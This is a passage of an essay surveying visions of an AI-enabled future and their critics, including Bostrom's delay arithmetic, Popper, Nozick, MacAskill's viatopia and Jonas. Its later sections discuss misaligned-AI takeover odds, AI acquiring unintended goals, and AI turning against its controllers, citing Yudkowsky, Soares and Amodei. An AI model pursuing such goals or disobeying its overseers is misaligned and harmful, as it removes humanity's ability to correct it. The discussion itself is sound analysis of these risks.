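Drexler, whose molecular assemblers were an earlier vision of abundance, had made the general argument in a 2018 talk. When total resources are about to grow enormously, he argued, each party gains far more from the growth than it could by taking its rivals' share, so even a selfish party should prefer a safe agreement to a risky struggle. He called the goal "Paretotopia", after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Economists call a change that makes some people better off and nobody worse off a Pareto improvement.

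In a simple model, the larger the surplus from AI, the less reason a country has to risk its share by trying to seize everything. Suppose two countries each have half of the world's output, and each doubling of income is worth as much to a country as the one before. Suppose also that a country that tried to seize everything and failed would be no richer than it is today. If AI multiplies output a thousandfold, each country gains about ten doublings by keeping an equal share and about eleven by seizing everything, so the attempt is worth making only if the chance of failure is below one in eleven. If AI raises output by only 50 per cent, sharing brings about 0.6 of a doubling and seizing everything brings about 1.6, so the attempt is worth making even with a 60 per cent chance of failure.

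This works for things people consume, where the eleventh doubling matters little, but power is a positional good, so its value to one party depends on others having less of it. In Alexander's example, if the United States grew by 150 per cent a year and China by 100 per cent, China would be a thousand times richer after ten years but still in danger, because America's economy would be nine times as large as China's and could crush it. This is why countries in *Plan A* have to agree on how fast they grow as well as on how they develop AI, and why a large surplus makes an agreement easier to reach but does not guarantee one.

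### Whether governments would agree, and for how long

Many readers liked the outcome but doubted that any government would pursue it. One commenter beneath the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that the scenario depends on political leaders believing in a race to superintelligence by 2028, and thought a government that did believe in one would be more likely to take over the AI companies. Another, in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, suspected that policymakers would find much of it too strange to be persuasive. Axios' *First look* listed a gridlocked Congress and tensions with China among the obstacles. When Axios asked Kokotajlo about them, he answered that it is still good to recommend what would be good, even to an audience that will probably not listen.

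According to Rodriguez and Cox, *Plan A* or something like it has a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening by its creators' own estimate, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if governments carry it out. Alexander defends the exercise with the economist Milton Friedman's idea that real political change comes in a crisis and goes to whoever has a plausible plan ready. Kokotajlo has also changed the order of the steps, and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese laboratories build largely on American advances, so slower American progress would slow them too. The limits that Altman, Brockman and Amodei called for in November make this first step look less remote than it did in July.

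An agreement with China remains the hardest part. Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that China would sign to see American algorithms and gain time to catch up, and that Washington would refuse for the same reasons. Beijing, in turn, would see a deal that preserved America's lead as containment. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that China may see no need for a deal. It leads in batteries, electricity and industrial robots, and its leaders may not believe that being eight months behind in AI would be fatal. The *Plan A* team replied that whichever country is falling behind has more reason to want a deal, so the United States would become more interested if China caught up. They may be right, but both countries have to want a deal at the same time, which is most likely when neither is confident of winning.

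The same critic objected that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, the American president and Xi Jinping argue over a risky Chinese training method, threaten each other, and agree to ban it. Two governments able to wreck each other's AI industries would want firmer rules before signing. The team answered that it had debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better design, and thought that even a loose arrangement would improve on the current race. The last point is reasonable, but it is about whether the deal would be good for the world, and the objection was that governments would not accept it.

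Even a signed agreement might not last, which is the scenario's main reason for not going even more slowly. Alexander notes that the START treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons held for decades, but that the last one was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so a dangerous system that now requires a datacentre the size of a city might one day run on a university's computers, where inspectors could not find it. He concludes that governments should get what they want from the agreement within a decade or two.

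Others would stop for longer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes postponing superintelligence until people can develop it safely, potentially for decades. In the discussion hosted by the AI Futures Project, one commenter suggested dismantling the factories that make advanced chips, so that if the agreement collapsed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild them and diplomats would have time to revive it. The reply was that this might be as good as *Plan A* or better, but that the main drawback was the larger advantage a secret project would gain if nobody else had advanced AI. The choice between *Plan A* and a longer pause depends on how long governments can keep to an agreement and how hard alignment proves to be.

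### What a year's delay costs

A longer pause also means that people die whom AI might have saved. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. If AI prevented all of these deaths from the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would lead to about 60 million deaths, or 0.75 per cent of the 8 billion people now alive. Extinction would kill all 8 billion. Counting only people who already exist, a year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only half of all deaths, that threshold drops to about 0.4 percentage points.

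How long it is worth waiting depends on the starting risk and the pace of safety research. Suppose research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If the risk starts at 2 per cent, the first year of waiting removes only 0.2 percentage points, so it is better to go ahead at once. If it starts at 10 per cent, the first year removes a full point, and waiting is worthwhile for three years. If it starts at 50 per cent, waiting is worthwhile for about eighteen years.

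The calculation treats every death alike, which is fair if AI would give everyone a very long life. If AI would only cure diseases, most of those who died during the delay would be old people who lost a few years each, whereas in an extinction children would lose whole lifetimes. In that case a smaller reduction in risk would justify a year's delay.

### Counting people who do not exist yet

Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003), the best-known version of the calculation, also counts future people. It conservatively estimates that every second of delay in settling the local supercluster of galaxies forgoes 10¹⁴ potential lives that its stars could have supported. This seems at first to give a utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible whoever enjoys it, a reason to hurry.

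He concluded the opposite, because galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, arriving ten million years late would waste 1 per cent of that time, while extinction would waste all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same reasoning, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by even a ten-millionth of a percentage point. If future people count equally, the 60 million deaths a year hardly affect the answer.

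The argument convinces only those who think that failing to create a happy person is a loss comparable to a death, and many people do not. It also does not justify waiting forever, since nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could end humanity in the meantime. If those other dangers carry a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year, delay makes sense only while each year of it lowers the risk from AI by more than that. Under that assumption, if the AI risk starts at 10 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the wait should end after about 22 years, with the risk near 1 per cent. Binder (2021) weighed the same two kinds of danger in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent. Alexander reaches a similar view without a model, and thinks the right delay is decades, not centuries.

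### Bostrom's case for a short wait

In 2026 Bostrom returned to the question and counted only people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. On average, people now alive have about 40 years left. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07 per cent a year, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence immediately, with a probability *x* of killing everyone, would then give a higher life expectancy than never launching it if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below 97 per cent.

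This figure depends on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same formula would give 33 per cent. The formula also compares launching now with never launching, when the practical choice is between launching now and launching later. And a gamble can raise the average lifespan while killing nearly everyone who takes it. Bostrom himself observes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately.

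He therefore builds models in which safety research lowers the risk over time. In most of them, the best wait is no more than a few years. A long delay is justified only when the starting risk is high and research moves at a moderate pace, because very fast research makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow research makes waiting pointless. Giving less weight to the distant future usually lengthens the best wait, while a large improvement in the quality of life shortens it. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally want an earlier date than people who are young and comfortable.

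Bostrom's models overstate the harm of waiting, at least for short delays. To represent an average of 40 remaining years, he assumes that one person in 40, or 2.5 per cent, dies every year. That would be 200 million deaths a year, over three times the number he gives at the start of the paper. In his basic model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*), where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence and *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is eight months at his death rate and about eleven years at the actual rate of 0.75 per cent. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because the people alive today would grow older during a long delay and die at a higher rate, but his own principles still imply a wait much longer than eight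 months.

Bostrom's advice about when to pause is more robust. He would move quickly until researchers have the actual system, then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely, because they can learn much more about safety once they can test the system and use it to help them. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a pause could backfire. An early one could use up the public's patience before the dangerous period begins, an exemption for national security could push the work into military programmes, and a temporary ban could become permanent. He does not derive policy recommendations from the models, and in the online post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he says he left the case of future generations for later work that might never get done.

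In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he is old enough to gain more than most from early medical breakthroughs, but he fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. He and Bostrom disagree partly about whether to count only the interests of people alive today. People who want humanity to continue after their own deaths have good reason to reject that limit.

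*Plan A* can meet even the narrower test. On the generous assumption, postponing superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 would lead to up to 600 million deaths, so the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by 7.5 percentage points to be worthwhile. The actual toll would be lower, since expert-level AI would already be curing diseases by the mid-2030s. Hamamoto reports that Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, puts the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI at 72 per cent under *Plan A* and 25 per cent in a race. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt is the most hopeful about a race, at 55 per cent, but none of the authors puts *Plan A* below 70. These are guesses, and a takeover might not kill everyone. Still, the smallest gain they imply is about 15 points, twice what is needed to justify the delay. The estimates are all conditional on governments carrying out the plan competently,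 and a botched pause could delay superintelligence just as long while reducing the risk much less.

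## The case against aiming at a fixed utopia

Amodei, Altman and *Plan A* disagree about how fast to go, but they aim for much the same future. Other writers think nobody should aim at a fixed vision of the good society, because people cannot know in advance what the best society is and have done great harm by acting as if they could. Some would fix present evils one at a time, some want a framework in which many ways of life can coexist, and others want an intermediate state from which people could choose more wisely later.

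### Popper on blueprints

*Utopia and Violence*, by the philosopher Karl Popper (1948), begins with a plausible-sounding argument. On this argument, an action is rational only if it serves some end, so rational politics must first settle its ultimate end. That requires a blueprint of the ideal state and another of the path to it.

Popper calls this view utopianism and thinks it leads to violence. People can use physics to work out how to build a plough or an atomic bomb, but not whether they should, and they cannot use science to choose between two ideals of society. When argument cannot settle the matter, people with one ideal have to win over or crush those with another. Reaching the ideal also takes a long time, and ideas about what is desirable will change in the meantime. Planners who revise the goal each time may make no progress, so they come under pressure to keep it fixed by silencing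 critics.

Popper also made a practical objection in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he argued that planners who remodel a whole society change so many things at once that they cannot tell which change had which effect. They end up improvising, and they try to remould people who do not fit the plan. Popper preferred "piecemeal social engineering", in which reformers alter one institution, watch what happens and correct their mistakes before altering the next.

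Karl Popper wanted reformers to relieve misery and leave happiness to private effort. People who would never agree on an ideal society can agree that poverty, war and disease are evils, because they can see these evils around them. People also have a duty to help those who are suffering, but no similar duty to make a contented person happier. Popper held that "no generation must be sacrificed for the sake of future generations", which conflicts with any argument for delaying cures today for the sake of people who may live in a billion years.

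Much of what AI developers promise would pass Popper's test. Amodei's forecasts centre on disease and poverty, which Popper gave as examples of evils to fight. But Popper wanted people to fight them "by direct means", such as hospitals and a minimum income. DeepMind's plan to solve intelligence first and everything else afterwards is very indirect, although AlphaFold has already helped biologists.

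Popper's rule about misery has a well-known flaw. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out that if relieving suffering were all that mattered, a ruler who could painlessly destroy humanity ought to do so. Popper was proposing a priority for governments, not a complete morality, but the example shows that his rule does not explain why human survival matters, which is a large part of the debate about superintelligence. Piecemeal reform can also be hard to tell from utopian planning. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper counted the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal when he wrote his wartime books.

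### Protopia and the speed of change

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, reached a similar position as an enthusiast for technology. Eklof (2024), in *Protopia*, quotes the May 2011 blog post in which Kelly coined the word "protopia". Critics had called him a technological utopian, and he replied that he had never met a utopia he would want to live in. In *Slouching towards Protopia*, Kelly defines protopia as a state slightly better than yesterday's. It creates about as many new problems as benefits, which makes it very hard to picture. In an interview with Big Think, he put the improvement at 1 per cent a year, too little for anyone to notice at the time. Compounded over a century, that would make the world 2.7 times better, if such improvement could be measured.

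Learning from mistakes requires surviving them and, as Popper and Kelly both assume, being able to see what one change has done before the next arrives. Suppose a reform takes five years to show its effects. If the economy grows by 2 per cent a year, it will be about 10 per cent larger by then, and the results will still be useful. If the economy doubles every year, as *Plan A* allows, it will be 32 times as large, and society will have changed too much for the results to be useful.

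William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, raises a different objection in *Viatopia* (2026). He argues that superintelligence would bring many huge problems at once, and that protopians have no way to rank them. They could not say whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to improve security and cooperation, and they might choose a quick gain that leads to serious harm later. He compares their method to a hill-climbing algorithm, which takes any step that leads upwards and so can end up on top of a small hill instead of the highest one.

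A follower of Popper could answer that he warned against changes too fast to learn from, and that the remedy is to slow this one down. The capability thresholds that Altman and Brockman proposed would do so one step at a time. That is a good answer, but somebody has to decide to keep the steps small before any harm is visible, and people who attend only to the most urgent present evil would not. Piecemeal reform works while society changes slowly enough for people to learn from it, and keeping change that slow requires some view of where it is heading.

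### Why descriptions of utopia put people off

Even a harmless utopia may not appeal to many people. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky describes collecting utopias from books, adding some of his own and asking several hundred people to rate them. All of them averaged below 4 out of 5. He also went to the annual conference of the Society for Utopian Studies, where a common reason people gave for coming was that it was close by, and much of the talk was about dystopias.

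Karnofsky thinks detailed utopias tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien. They sound dull because they leave out conflict and challenge, which give people much of their satisfaction and many of their friendships and jokes. They sound homogeneous because a writer can describe only a few ways of living, and readers then imagine everybody forced into them. They sound alien because people value many things about their present lives that they could not list. His example is B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two* (1948), whose characters work four hours a day and spend the rest on art, sport and study. Each sentence of the summary he quotes describes something that sounds like an improvement, but the whole summary made him picture fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain.

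The description that scored best in Karnofsky's survey said little about daily life. In it, everyone can afford whatever they want and may do anything that does not interfere with others. A version centred on government did very badly, although most respondents were on the political left. Karnofsky wrote some of the descriptions, so the scores partly reflect his wording. Karnofsky thinks a utopia described only in terms of choices is hard to picture and therefore not very compelling.

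His survey is evidence about descriptions of utopia, and he does not conclude from it that a much better world is impossible. He points out that an accurate description of life today would probably have horrified most people a thousand years ago.

### One framework for many ways of life

Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas, saw a problem with the idea of utopia itself, not just with describing it. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988), he called the notion of a perfect whole, in which all good things coexist, "conceptually incoherent" because some great goods exclude one another. A society may have to limit liberty to feed the hungry or to protect the liberty of others, and "every choice may entail an irreparable loss". He wanted a balance between competing aims rather than a final harmony, and First Things' *The One and the Many* quotes him as calling that balance "necessarily unstable".

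Abundance would ease some of these conflicts. If food cost almost nothing, feeding the hungry would restrict anyone's liberty very little. But some of the conflicts Berlin described aren't about resources. Parents who want to raise a child strictly within their faith, and a child who wants to know about other lives, would still disagree even if both were rich.

The American philosopher Robert Nozick proposed letting people who disagree in this way live in separate communities. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he listed people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and the Buddha and doubted that any single society could be best for all of them. His "framework for utopia" is a world of many communities, each free to follow its own ideal and to be as strict as its members like. Nobody may impose an ideal on another community, and anyone may leave. Communities that people dislike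 would lose members, so society would improve by trial and error without anyone having to know the best way to live.

This arrangement depends on the right to leave, which people can use only if they know about other places, can afford to travel and find somewhere willing to take them. Advanced AI might make travel affordable, but communities could still refuse newcomers. Children are a harder case, as Nozick recognised, because a community can raise them to know nothing else. Digital minds, if they exist and matter morally, would be harder still, because a designer could build them never to want to leave, however badly their lives went.

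Somebody also has to stop a community from locking its gates or conquering its neighbours. That enforcer must be stronger than every community and have authority over all of them, so nobody can leave its reach. Liberals have long given this job to a state restrained by courts and a constitution. But such restraints work partly because officials, soldiers and citizens can refuse to cooperate, and an enforcer with superintelligent AI might not need their cooperation. An enforcer too weak to threaten anyone, however, could not protect people from a community with better AI. Nozick's framework avoids choosing one way of life for everyone, but it still requires people to agree on who holds the greatest power.

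### How a rich and free society could fall short

Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that such a world would come close to the best that people could achieve, even if it were also rich and peaceful. Most people would probably call it a utopia. Their essay *No Easy Eutopia*, part of MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), describes a "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion happy people who are free to do almost anything that harms nobody else. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings hardly suffer.

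They measure a future's value by comparing gambles. Extinction is worth 0, and a "best feasible future", at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, is worth 1. If a coin toss between the two is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia, that utopia is worth less than 0.5. They call a future worth more than 0.5 "mostly great".

The people of this utopia could be content and still be making a terrible mistake. Past societies kept slaves and subjugated women, and often even the victims saw nothing wrong with this. A future society might treat digital minds as property and give them far worse lives than they could have had. If it gave them votes instead, they could soon outnumber humans and take control, which would be a disaster if human values are especially important. It might fill the world with blissful beings who have no knowledge or friends, although knowledge and friendship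 matter too. The first people to reach other star systems might claim them permanently. In many of these cases, no choice is safe on every reasonable moral view.

Moorhouse and MacAskill treat value as a product of several factors to explain how one mistake could do so much damage. For example, a person with good work, money and friends but severe chronic pain may have a life much closer to the average than to the best. In their toy model, the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, each a random number between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the product averages only about 0.03, compared with about 0.48 for the best feasible future.

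By those figures, only about 1.5 per cent of futures are mostly great. The share is this low mainly because the five factors are multiplied together. If a future's value were their average instead, about 69 per cent of futures would reach half the value of the best. The estimate also assumes that the factors are independent, but a society that reasons well about one moral question probably reasons well about others. If all five factors always rose and fell together, multiplying them would give about 13 per cent.

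Their conclusion also depends on scale. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value, because 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most views on which value levels off once a civilisation is large and happy enough are just as demanding. If bad things are counted separately from good things and only the value of good things levels off, devoting even one part in 10²² of all resources to bad things could keep a vast civilisation from being mostly great. Subtracting bad things from good before the levelling-off avoids this problem, but then a tiny shift in the balance could turn a future no better than extinction into a near-perfect one.

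Many people would find the coin toss monstrous and take the guaranteed utopia, which on this measure means that the common-sense utopia is already mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view is not intuitively obvious, and they distinguish judging a gamble better from having the right to take it for everyone. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse adds that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one need not be barren or hollow. The historical part of their argument does not depend on claims about gambles or galaxies. There is little reason to expect abundance to cure our moral blindness, since abundance did not create the moral blindness of earlier societies.

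If they are right, preventing extinction is only part of the task. MacAskill gives an example in which the chance of survival is 80 per cent and a surviving future would be worth 10 per cent of the best possible one. Eliminating the risk of extinction would then add 2 per cent of the best future's value (0.2 × 10), whereas making the surviving future as good as possible would add 72 per cent (0.8 × 90). The second gain is 36 times as large, but MacAskill recognises that it may be far harder to achieve, and he concludes only that the two tasks have roughly similar priority.

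### Viatopia and the long reflection

MacAskill's own proposal follows from this uncertainty. Even if nobody knows what the best future is, people can try to reach a position from which they could find out, just as a teenager with no career in mind can still see the value of a good education. He calls this position viatopia, an intermediate stage that leaves society "on track for a near-best future."

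The American political philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. Forethought proposes a similar list of "societal primary goods", which would help a society achieve whatever future it wanted. MacAskill suggests material abundance as one such means, along with scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that would help a society choose its direction, such as keeping many futures open and arranging public debate so that better arguments win over time.

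MacAskill and Toby Ord developed an earlier version of the idea, called the "long reflection". Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe and then take its time to work out what kind of society would be best. Viatopia is broader, and Nozick's framework could be another version of it. MacAskill no longer assumes that the reflection must be long, because superintelligent AI could do a lot of thinking quickly.

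Critics of the long reflection say the plan is circular. Making humanity safe might require a world authority, rules for settling space and decisions about which AI systems to trust. These choices are hard to reverse, and they are among the questions people were supposed to reflect on first. It is also unclear who would declare the reflection finished. One commenter on Forethought's newsletter thought that "we" would never agree on anything so large, and called the hope of consensus "an intellectual utopianism in itself". Viatopia needs less agreement than a utopia does, but it still needs someone to write a stable set of rules that nobody can easily overturn.

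The definition is also looser than it looks. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the fully annotated version of the essay, counts a society as a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A society with a 60 per cent chance of a future nine-tenths as good as the best, and a 40 per cent chance of extinction, would qualify with 54 per cent of that value. Few people would call that a safe place to stop and think, and it lacks the low risk of catastrophe on MacAskill's own list.

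A reader replying to *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* asked when a viatopian would act differently from a protopian, since both want the goods on the list. The reader also suggested that markets, competition law and redistributive taxes might suffice as a viatopia. Another reader objected that markets alone can be efficient while one person has everything and billions live in misery, so a good outcome would depend mostly on the redistribution.

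Viatopia gives useful guidance when one option would rule out the others for good, as with the ownership of space. The lack of owners for other star systems harms nobody today, so a protopian would leave the matter alone. A viatopian would want rules in place before the first arrivals could claim everything permanently. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* also recommends acting early to prevent a dictatorship based on advanced AI, and its other proposals include commitments that expire on a fixed date.

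MacAskill's list gives much less guidance when the goods on it conflict. He criticised protopians for being unable to choose between speeding AI up and slowing it down, but his own list includes both abundance and safety without weighting them. He does favour slowing the rapid self-improvement of AI, but that advice comes from his judgement that mistakes made during it could be permanent. People who will die of cancer next year could reply that their loss is permanent too.

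### The years in between

Some positive visions of AI describe a destination, such as the common-sense utopia, while others, such as protopia and Nozick's framework, describe a process that could lead almost anywhere. A process has the advantage of leaving people room to discover that they were wrong about the good life. But choosing a process does not explain how to start it, and most visions of either kind include little about the years between the present and the world they describe.

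Those years may be the most dangerous. AI could give one group a decisive advantage before courts, treaties or Nozick's enforcer were strong enough to stop it, and the prospect of permanent abundance might make rivals compete harder for position. The lists of benefits that company leaders usually offer, with cures for disease and cheap energy at the top, don't address these problems. *Plan A* is unusual in describing the transition year by year. Popper would have been wary of that too, because his definition of utopianism included a blueprint of the path. His own method suggests treating such a plan as a first draft and revising it as each stage reveals the planners' mistakes.

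## The case for putting warnings before hopes

People can correct a plan as they go only if they survive its mistakes. The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas thought some mistakes with modern technology would be too large to learn from, so he argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that people should pay attention to frightening forecasts before hopeful ones. He was thinking of ecological damage and biotechnology, but many people who warn about AI reason in much the same way.

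### Jonas's heuristics of fear

Jonas argues that technology now has worldwide and often irreversible effects that its users cannot predict well, whereas in earlier centuries nobody could have wiped out humanity even by trying. *Hans Jonas’s Noble ‘Heuristics of Fear’* (Dinneen, 2014) quotes the rule he draws from this, "to give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss". Jonas justifies the rule with an ethical axiom that nobody may ever gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole. A future in which people survived but could no longer act freely and responsibly would also break the axiom, because humanity would have lost its essence.

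A milder version of the rule follows from arithmetic. Suppose heeding an alarm does 1 unit of harm and ignoring a true one does 100. Heeding it is then worthwhile whenever it has more than a 1 per cent chance of being true, even if most such alarms prove false. Jonas's own version is much stricter. He thought no benefit could justify risking extinction, so he would refuse to weigh that risk against the deaths AI might prevent, as Bostrom does.

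The strict version gives no answer when every option puts humanity at risk, as would happen if giving up advanced AI left people more exposed to an engineered pandemic. The rule also doesn't settle whose bad forecast should count. In Khosla Ventures' *AI*, the investor Vinod Khosla looks forward to a post-scarcity economy like that of *Star Trek* and calls the dystopian view "cognitively lazy". Yet he argues for speed by forecasting that China could otherwise win the AI race and spread its political system. He calls falling behind "by far the largest danger that scares me". A follower of Jonas could reply that extinction is permanent, while great powers eventually decline. But a dictatorship with advanced AI might be permanent too, so people would still have to judge which disaster was more likely.

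Jonas also valued fear because he thought it helps people discover what they care about. "We know much sooner what we do not want than what we want," he wrote. Someone who recoils from a picture of a drugged and contented population learns that they value something besides contentment. Franzini Tibaldeo (2015), in *The Heuristics of Fear*, points out that Jonas considered fear a useful "first word" in the search for the good, but not the last word.

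Fearing for people who will be born in two hundred years takes effort, whereas a threat to one's own life is frightening at once. Jonas therefore thought people had a duty to imagine distant harms and a further duty to let themselves be moved by what they imagined.

People also agree more readily on what counts as disaster than on what counts as flourishing, as Popper argued when he asked governments to fight misery. Rival governments can therefore sign a treaty to prevent an outcome without agreeing on the long-term future they want. But futures without a catastrophe vary enormously, and a list of things to avoid does not help anyone choose among them.

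### Each hope and its matching fear

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorts the main hopes and fears about AI into four pairs. These pairs fit the promises people make about AI today.

| Hope | Matching fear | A promise of this kind | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity | Amodei's lifespan of 150 years | People alter their bodies and minds so much that the survivor is someone else |
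| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant | Musk's optional work | Nobody needs the people whom machines have freed |
| Gratification: AI fulfils desires | Alienation: people become redundant to one another | Banks's Culture, whose citizens do much as they please | People prefer the company of machines |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against people | Amodei's coalition of democracies with military superiority | The AI that secured the superiority stops taking orders |

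Cave and Dihal argue that control connects each hope to its fear. This is clearest for dominance and uprising, since an army of machines is a weapon or an enemy depending on whom it obeys. It also fits ease and obsolescence. Workers who own the machines, as Wilde wanted, can enjoy the time off, while workers whose employer owns the machines may lose their wages. Control explains less about alienation. A man who gives up his friends for an AI companion may have complete control over it and still be isolated, because it gives him what he wanted.

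If Cave and Dihal are right, a hopeful picture is incomplete unless it includes the conditions that keep the hope from turning into the matching fear. That is a good reason to add warnings to hopes, but not to put the warnings first. They also caution that these pictures may have little to do with the real technology and can still influence how people develop, deploy and regulate it. Unrealistic fears of an AI uprising could therefore distort a law as badly as unrealistic hopes of paradise.

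### Dystopias in which the promises come true

Some of the best-known dystopias are set in societies that delivered what a utopia promises. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in small underground rooms. At the press of a button the Machine gives them food, music, medicine or a hot bath, and they talk by screen to thousands of acquaintances. Vashti is content with this life and reluctant to travel to see her son, who wants to meet her in person. When the Machine starts to fail, people complain about the spoiled music and foul bathwater, then get used to them. Nobody understands the whole Machine well enough to repair it, so the people who depend on it die when it stops.

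In Forster's story, much of the harm comes before the Machine breaks down. People have grown physically weak and find touch disgusting, but they do not mind because the Machine still gives them everything they ask for. No machine rebels, and no tyrant seizes power. A later section considers whether people living on payments might gradually lose political influence.

Aldous Huxley published *Brave New World* in 1932, two years after Keynes's essay. His World State has ended war, poverty and loneliness, and its citizens look young until they die. It achieves this by growing embryos in bottles for five castes, training children in their sleep to love their place in society, and handing out a pleasant drug called soma. Mustapha Mond, one of its rulers, says the state could easily cut the lower castes' working day to three or four hours. It once tried a four-hour day in Ireland, but people became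 restless and took more soma. The state therefore leaves labour-saving inventions unused, out of the same worry about idleness that Keynes had raised.

Dinneen notes that Jonas credited *Brave New World* with a "heuristic function", and the novel illustrates Jonas's point well. Citizens of the World State would report high life satisfaction in a survey, so readers who still recoil must care about something that such a survey does not measure. Mond admits that the state has given up art, free science and deep attachments for stability, but a reader who thought pleasure was the only good would have little to object to. People disagree much more about a contented population that has lost its freedom than about extinction.

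The stories are better evidence of what readers value than of what machines will do, because neither author shows that comfort has to bring such losses. Huxley combined comfort with castes and conditioning, but a real society could have comfort without them. Forster's link is more plausible, since people do lose skills they no longer use, though a prudent society could keep training engineers.

### Two recent warnings

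In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" means superintelligence built with anything like present methods and understanding. They argue that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, by adjusting billions of numbers until the system performs well, and that nobody can read the system's goals from those numbers. In their view, training a system to succeed gives it drives, but not reliably the ones its makers intended. They compare this to evolution, which shaped people to seek energy-rich food, yet people invented sweeteners with no calories. They expect that a superintelligence with unintended goals would want resources that people use, and that people would lose the contest for them.

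Yudkowsky and Soares add that humanity would get only one attempt. Engineers normally learn from failures, but if a system powerful enough to kill everyone failed, nobody would be left to learn from it. They want an international treaty that bans further progress towards superintelligence and puts large collections of advanced chips under supervision, with military force as a last resort against violators. Their reasoning resembles Jonas's, but they claim far more than he needed to, since their title expresses near certainty and his rule applies even if the chance of extinction is small.

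Amodei followed his essay on the benefits of AI with one on its dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in January 2026. He asks readers to imagine his "country of geniuses" as a real nation of 50 million people that appears in about 2027 and can think and act ten times as fast as any other. He then asks what a national security adviser should worry about. Amodei lists five dangers:

- The country might have hostile goals of its own.
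- Terrorists might use its people to cause destruction.
- A dictator or a company might use them to seize power.
- Even peaceful competition might cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth.
- The speed of change might destabilise society in ways nobody foresees.

Amodei rejects the argument that training will inevitably make AI systems seek power. According to this argument, a system trained on many kinds of task would learn that power helps with nearly all of them, and would then seek it everywhere. Amodei replies that neat theories about AI behaviour have often proved wrong, and that real models absorb a wide range of humanlike personalities from their training text rather than pursuing one goal single-mindedly. He is not wholly reassured by this, because a model might still conclude that it was playing a video game whose aim was to eliminate the other players, or decide that humanity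 deserved to die for its treatment of animals.

This narrows the disagreement, because Yudkowsky and Soares need only the claim that a powerful system's goals will differ from the intended ones, and a mixture of strange personalities fits that claim as well as a single strange goal does. Amodei's objection is a stronger argument against their certainty than against their fear. He thinks the odds are good if people act carefully, so in January he asked for limited rules and said that stronger ones should wait for stronger evidence. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei presents himself as the reasonable man between two extremes when the dangers are not evenly balanced.

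Eight months later, Amodei had changed his mind about how much caution was enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called on developers to slow the improvement of AI models so that work on safety could keep up. He began with his hopes and recalled that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. For him, the hope and the warning support each other because he fears losing the future he wants.

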